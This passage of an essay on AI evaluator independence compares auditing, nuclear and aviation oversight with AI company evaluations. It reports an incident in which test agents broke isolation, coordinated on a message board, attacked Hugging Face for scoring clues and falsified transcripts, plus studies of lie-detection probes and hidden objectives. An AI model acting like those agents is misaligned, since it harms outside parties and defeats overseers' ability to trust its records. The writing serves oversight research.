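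Duflo and colleagues caution that the remedy may be harder to transfer than the diagnosis. Their experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat also had a regulator willing to shut plants down, a surplus of auditors who wanted the work, and a quantity that a second person could measure again within days. Tests of AI systems may be similarly repeatable. If a developer keeps the tested version of a coding agent available, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests, probably at modest cost. An auditor's judgment of whether managers take safety warnings seriously is much harder to back-check, because two careful people could interview the same staff and disagree.

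### Whether rotation helps

Replacing the auditor every few years is a milder reform, because the auditee still chooses and pays the auditor. Its main purpose is to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the auditee. It may also make auditors more careful, since a successor could find and expose their mistakes.

The EU requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. They can extend the limit to 20 years by inviting bids, or to 24 if two firms audit jointly, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). The United States requires only a change of partner within the firm. The Government Accountability Office studied firm rotation as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required, according to an accounting textbook on Pressbooks. The office was unconvinced that rotation was the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence.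 In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted to stop the US audit regulator from requiring firm rotation, and the regulator dropped the idea.

Italy has long required audit firms to rotate after nine years, and in 2006 it added a six-year limit for audit partners. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, used Italian data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two rules. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs that managers had manipulated reported profits, such as unusually large gaps between reported profit and cash received. These signs were 26% to 36% weaker with a new partner. They did not weaken further with a new firm, and investors seemed to find the company's reported profits less informative after the firm changed.

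The Italian data can't show whether partner rotation would work without firm rotation, because Italy never had partner rotation alone. The results seem to support rotating only partners, but Horton and colleagues suggest that partners may do better work because they know a rival firm will eventually inspect it. If so, partner rotation would achieve less where firms could stay forever. A study they cite found no benefit from partner rotation in the United States, where firms can stay.

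Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found nearly the opposite in European data on key audit matters, the issues that auditors report as most significant. A new firm brought a fresh look, while a new partner seemed to have less influence. Federsel calls the research on rotation inconclusive, which seems right.

Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat's old rules limited a firm to three years at a plant, but the reports were still unreliable because each new firm had the same reasons to please the plant. Rotation also requires a supply of competent replacements. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, found that the number of audit firms in the EU had fallen significantly since the reform and that a few firms still dominated the market.

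### Independence in safety engineering

Safety engineers vary the required independence with the stakes. IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below. The people who assess whether the system is safe enough must be more independent at higher levels:

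| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
| --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | A person with no direct responsibility for the work |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or a separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the more independent assessor is appropriate if the design is novel or complex, or if the developers have little experience with similar systems.

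The requirement for "a separate organisation" is weaker than it sounds, because that organisation can be part of the same company as long as its management and resources are separate from the developers'. Such an assessor may well catch a problem an engineer overlooked or withstand pressure from one manager. But if the whole company is desperate to meet a deadline, the assessor's own managers probably are too.

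Boeing was in that position with the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had for decades delegated some of its work to engineers at the manufacturers. The FAA used to appoint these delegates itself, but under a newer system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing therefore chose, paid and could dismiss many of the people who checked its aircraft for the government. The SEC's principles would rule out this arrangement for an accountant.

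Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's FAA representatives, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure.

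Delegation was only one cause. Boeing also gave the FAA incomplete information about the software, and FAA staff working alone might have missed the danger too. Congress still considered the arrangement bad enough to change. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of the company's representatives individually and forbids the company to interfere with their work.

### What distance costs

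The FAA had serious reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone in the government, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Opponents of auditor rotation similarly argue that a new auditor needs time to learn the client's business and where its records tend to go wrong. Earlier research cited by Horton and colleagues found more audit failures at the start of an engagement, and lower quality in the first two or three years. Duflo and colleagues accept the point and suggest assigning financial auditors for several years rather than one, because learning a client's books takes a lot of effort. It could take even more at an AI company that rebuilds its internal tools every few months, where an outsider with three weeks might spend two of them working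 out what the logs mean.

This is a good argument for letting auditors work closely with the auditee for a long time, but a much weaker one for letting the auditee choose, pay or dismiss them. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They work there every day, can go almost anywhere without notice, and get to know the equipment and the staff, but the NRC employs them. The plants' operators cover most of the NRC's costs through compulsory fees, much as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat, and an operator can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspector.

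Familiarity is the remaining threat to independence, since inspectors see the same people every day for years. The NRC therefore limits them to seven years at a site. That is longer than the five years an American audit partner gets, but it seems reasonable because an inspector has to learn a whole power station. The NRC also restricts inspectors' ownership of shares in the nuclear industry.

Even an independent inspector with good access can miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though the plant had resident inspectors. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on earlier leaks of this kind.

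## How independent AI evaluators are

Unlike resident inspectors at nuclear plants, evaluators inside AI companies have no regulator backing them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*), and nothing obliges them to invite the same people back. Evaluators wrote most of the rules on their independence themselves.

### The AEF-1 standard

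The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist covering the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. The standard is voluntary, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

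Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) is a critique that quotes the standard's main clauses. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". So an evaluator that OpenAI controls cannot meet the standard when it evaluates OpenAI, but one partly owned by a competitor of OpenAI can, as long as it discloses the competitor's shares. The accountants' code is stricter because it does not let an accountant deal with a serious conflict just by disclosing it.

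"Control" is also a high bar. A developer that provided 20% of an evaluator's income would exceed the 15% share at which the accountants' code calls for extra precautions, but it arguably would not control the evaluator.

AEF-1's access provisions cover time as well as systems, and give 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs, NPR reports. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model but provided four, and that it had narrowed its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. AEF-1 evidently did not get SecureBio more time, but it did lead SecureBio to tell readers how rushed the work was, which few system cards do.

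The standard also makes evaluators more open about what a company held back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 with an AEF-1 checklist, opens by stating that, except where noted, the four participating companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers of an ordinary system card cannot know whether anything important was removed.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

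On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Six days later the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions for making such arrangements credible:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. They should keep editorial control, and disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest.
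2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should redact their reports only for a few specified reasons.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
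5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. This includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Many others work for organisations that evaluate AI or hope to shape the field, such as Transluce's chief executive Jacob Steinhardt, AVERI's Miles Brundage, and staff of METR and SecureBio. These signatories have an interest in companies hiring more evaluators, but parts of the letter would cost evaluators money, especially the limit on other business with the companies they assess.

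Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may already fail that condition. It has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic uses different criteria. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still have a lot of other business to lose.

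### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has been tracing funding ties between AI companies and academia, responded to the letter with sharp criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a blog post of 28 November. He observes that some billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund charities that help set up organisations that evaluate AI. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He argues that putting a nonprofit between a company and its evaluator does not remove these ties, so the public has reason to doubt that the evaluator is independent, whatever the people involved intend.

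Bak-Coleman takes a test of evaluators' independence from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Under that policy, staff imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply the test to an imaginary group called Cleaner Futures, which inspects BP and Shell with money from a charity called Carboniferous Giving.

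People involved in the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. On 3 December Bak-Coleman published a second post, which listed gaps in the standard and called the evaluations "captured", a stronger charge than saying they look bad. As evidence, the post cites ties that AEF-1 permits or does not address, but it gives no example of anyone softening a finding. Its objections vary in strength.

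**Shared funders.** Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This objection seems right about disclosure, since METR's public information leaves the same gap. METR names many of its donors and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its funding page lists neither an equivalent rule for those companies' investors nor the donors' shareholdings.

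The direction of any bias is less clear. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if METR's findings hurt the company. But much of the money Bak-Coleman traces comes from charities concerned with existential risk, and a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. Disclosing the shareholdings would at least let readers judge for themselves.

**Past employment.** AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left the developer last month. Scientific journals usually apply a longer period. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators with past ties to OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among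 others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, contributed to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model's behaviour on mental health.

The general wording of section 2.4 arguably covers both cases, since a recent job or contract with the developer is a potential conflict. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions listed. Adding a question about the past four years would fix this with very little extra work.

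Keeping former employees out altogether would be much harder. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that expert evaluators will probably have crossed paths professionally with people at the companies. This is a fair reply to the complaint about staff moving around a small field, but it isn't a reason for an evaluator to leave the move out of the checklist.

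**Pending job offers.** Bak-Coleman's most troubling example comes from METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the job talks in the same report, although the checklist didn't ask about them, and Bak-Coleman's account relies on those disclosures.

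Even with disclosure, readers cannot tell what difference the job talks made. Anthropic's redactions had already forced readers to trust METR's judgment more than METR considered ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taking the evaluator off the project, or having someone without such ties redo that person's part, would have been a better safeguard.

It is also unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress worries people concerned about safety but attracts investors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR's staff "had complete independence to form their own conclusions". McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder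 to check. His statement about independence is useful testimony that nobody at Anthropic dictated the result, but it comes from the company being audited and does not address the job talks.

**Stakes held by competitors.** Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

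A competitor's stake would, if anything, give an assessor a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. That matters less to readers who worry that an assessment will hide problems, but it gives OpenAI an easy way to dismiss an unwelcome finding. The stake could also make OpenAI reluctant to share sensitive information.

**Personal ties.** Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In a hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before evaluating the company, and no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

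In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. METR does not disclose which staff had which relationships, so outsiders can't tell how many would have to step aside under such a rule.

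An evaluator who wants access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR has acknowledged this, writing that working with non-public models and using companies' products without paying the full cost "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies." Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this incentive.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, which is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, is reviewing part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. A trial period for a new evaluator is understandable, but it means SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to expand SecureBio's role.

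Better contracts can help a little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, which would make it harder for a developer to cut off an evaluator who had started to find problems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) goes further and recommends written terms that last several years and cover renewal. In its account, independence depends on the evaluator's character and on who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access. But even a five-year contract runs out, and in the fifth year the evaluator would be in much the same position as SecureBio is today. Gyges makes the broader point that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

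Bak-Coleman is right about several gaps in AEF-1's checklist, and the evaluators could close most of them with a few extra questions. But disclosure cannot make an evaluator less dependent on future access. METR has publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support one of its central claims. This is some evidence of independence, because an evaluator wholly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would not have done that. Outsiders cannot, however, see any criticisms that METR decided to leave out.

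### Who pays the evaluators

METR has not accepted money from AI companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations. As of November 2026, its website named 17 donors or groups of donors. They include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which provided METR's first large grant. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

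The website does not list how much each donor gave, so readers can't apply a test like the accountants' 15% threshold to METR or tell which donor it depends on most.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens are a payment in kind, since running advanced agents on long tasks can be expensive. They don't increase anyone's salary, but losing them could force METR to cut back its tests.

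Every way of paying evaluators leaves the company under audit with some means of pressure:

| Source of money | What the company could threaten | Who else could apply pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees from the company | To end the contract, and any other business it does with the evaluator | Few others |
| Free computing credits | To withdraw them or charge the full price | Few others |
| Philanthropy | Little directly, unless its investors are also donors | Large donors |
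| A pooled industry fund | To stop contributing, or to lobby for lenient rules on who qualifies | Other AI companies and the fund's managers |
| Government money | To lobby for budget cuts | Ministers and officials |

Client fees are the easiest funding to arrange but the worst for independence, for the reasons the Enron case and credit ratings illustrate. Philanthropy is better, but donors can change their priorities, and Koivula and Tlaie call it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly argued in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

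Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even the most demanding level of audit would cost several million dollars a year, so the fund could pay for much more auditing than anyone does now.

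The fund resembles the pool that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment, with the large difference that AI companies could leave it. A company that stopped contributing would hurt every assessor at once, so its withdrawal would be easy to notice. A less visible risk is that the companies influence the rules. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to help start the fund, and want industry to have a say in who qualifies as an assessor. They also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on private bodies that would check AI companies' work, also separates paying from evaluating, and treats collecting the money and distributing it as distinct problems.

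Government funding would make an evaluator financially independent of AI companies, but the evaluator could still depend on their goodwill for access. The UK AI Security Institute both supports METR and tests models itself, but a public grant does not guarantee access to a company's models. The same is true of every row in the table, since a company that pays nothing can still refuse access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" because they can refuse. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

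According to Reuters, AI companies worried about leaks have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their secrets from rivals, but this restriction could make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. A small evaluation organization with most of its experts at a single company would find it harder to stop working with that company.

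### The OpenAI dismissals

An embedded evaluator also depends on the company's employees, who know which logs are incomplete and which incidents went unreported. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

CNBC reports that OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired were "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

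Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this characterisation, saying it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

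The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a company's proper rule about confidential material while trying to help an evaluator. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right, because an engineer who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed has a good reason to say as little as possible.

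Whether employees speak openly to assessors matters a lot for a claim such as OpenAI's that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One employee who remembers a strange incident could lead an assessor to the log that refutes the claim. If the employee keeps quiet, the claim looks better supported than it is, and the assessor may never learn that evidence was missing.

The fifth condition in the forum's letter, on candid one-on-one conversations, would help with this. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. But Reuters found that some companies were discussing having employees watch embedded evaluators at work. An observer might well prevent a leak, but few engineers would criticise their managers in front of one.

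Private interviews alone would not reassure staff who expect an investigation afterwards. OpenAI could tell staff in writing what they may share with assessors, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. It could also let an outsider run an anonymous survey asking staff whether they feel free to talk, as the 2016 survey at Boeing asked about undue pressure. The results would be much better evidence than Balesni's second-hand account or the company's denial.

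## Access: whether the auditor saw enough

An auditor needs the logs even if a company's staff speak freely, and has to know whether any are missing. *Depth* of access is how far into a system and a company an auditor can look. An auditor with shallow access can only send the model prompts and read its outputs. One with deeper access can also examine the model's internals (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), its training data and the company's documents, and can question staff. *Completeness* means that the auditor received everything relevant.

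An auditor can have deep access without complete access, or the reverse. One developer might give an auditor full access to a model's internals but not disclose that it also runs another model. Another might show only what its agents wrote and did, but for every run. The complete logs would probably be more useful for checking OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because a missing run could contain an attempt.

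Auditors generally know how deep their access is, because they notice when a company refuses a request. It is much harder for them to judge whether they have seen everything relevant, because a log that nobody mentions looks the same to an outsider as one that doesn't exist.

### Levels of access

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work with AI companies as audits of GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the word.

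*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels (ALs), which describe what an evaluator receives. The AALs of Brundage and colleagues instead describe how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Sending prompts and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
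| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, white-box | All internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Deeper access mainly helps evaluators avoid missing a danger. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to help or just unwilling. Evaluators have a better chance of finding out if they can test a version that doesn't refuse or read the model's written reasoning. Access can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators with more time and background information can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it.

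Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Evaluators have had anywhere from no time before a model's release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Companies have some good reasons to limit auditors' access. An evaluator can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a leaked report on the weaknesses of a safety filter would help attackers. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. They are less confident about newer technical tools that would let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its secrets. These tools probably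 need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

The access levels indicate little about whether the auditor's information is complete. Even at AL3, where the information is described as "comprehensive", the developer decides what to include, and evaluators often have no way to verify that nothing is missing.

### What more access buys

Companies and auditors argue mostly from intuition about how deep an auditor's access should be. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulated audits to measure the value of deeper access, data and computing power (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

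Their simulated auditor was a *probe*, a small neural network they trained to answer one question about another model. They varied the probe's access to the model's internals, its amount of data (queries or transcripts), and its size, which was their measure of computing power. They trained a probe for every combination and scored it on cases not used in training. They then drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from high access with little data to low access with a lot of data, an auditor can make up for missing access with more data.

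The probes had three tasks, and the results differed a lot between them.

**Estimating unfairness.** Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that make a yes-or-no decision from five inputs. The probe estimated each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is calculated from outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them needs little else.

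**Detecting manipulation.** The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that received only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also received the number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the layer of the network closest to the output, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains traces of the input that the model really received.

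The researchers tested a probe that had to tell which of a model's replies were lies. They used four language models that anyone can download, versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

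This last result gives the company and the auditor room to negotiate, because a company that won't open up a whole model might agree to share one layer. But how much access the auditor needs depends on the model. Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could make up for having no layers. Access to deeper layers also kept helping Mistral's auditor, so a rule based on Llama would have given that auditor too little.

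The lie detectors also worked much less well on unfamiliar lies. The researchers had trained them on models instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access, the probes scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something. More data sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they learned the quirks of the training examples. So an auditor with excellent access and a detector that scores 0.99 could be badly overconfident.

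In these simulations, Goyal and colleagues knew which replies were lies and needed to know in order to train the probes, but a real auditor usually doesn't know. Their contour plots show whichever of 64 runs did best on the test cases, and an auditor without an answer key could not tell which run that was. Extra computing power rarely helped with manipulation or lies, but the largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, so this finding does not apply to an auditor who has thousands of AI agents read logs. A cleverer method might also achieve more with the same access.

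They did not test completeness. The simulated developer could swap one response for another, but never withheld a batch of transcripts.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Goyal and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that depth of access matters for language models. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it prompts did not.

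### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders trying to find out whether an AI company had shown them enough. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that included many impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

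On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
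2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last of these. It also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read was from 7 July or later.

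The researchers had deep access in some respects. According to METR, OpenAI provided unredacted transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse them. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

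The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. It called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the researchers had been able to run the model, they could have changed the instructions and seen whether the agents still attacked. Transcripts alone show what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not what they would have done in slightly different circumstances.

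### Finding out what was missing

The researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got about 200 more, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

On the second visit they found a way to measure how complete the transcripts were. Each message on the board had an author, so a complete set would include a transcript for every message. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could match only three of those 15 to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

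OpenAI then put together a larger set of transcripts through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the researchers repeated the test on another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a particular agent, leaving one unexplained.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity covered |
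| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The share on the last visit is below 99% because most of the transcripts had small gaps. For whole agents missing from the set, one miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7%, by the same formula as for the coding agent's failures. The researchers reasonably estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

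Other auditors could easily copy this test. It needs only two records of the same events, made in different ways, and a random sample from one to look up in the other. The test is weaker when both records come from the auditee, as they did here. It would also miss any agent that never posted on the board, and the researchers did find some agents communicating elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the system that hosted it. The researchers thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but did not check it carefully.

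The records could also be wrong even if OpenAI handed over everything it had in good faith. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had also copied the message board only after agents gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out.

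The extra visits changed the findings considerably. Cotra told the New York Times, in a story that also ran in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the team understood the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. The researchers also learned of the successful falsifications on the last visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers' report would have covered the same seven questions but missed important parts of the answers or got them wrong.

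### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They had AI agents do most of the reading, then spot-checked the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered.

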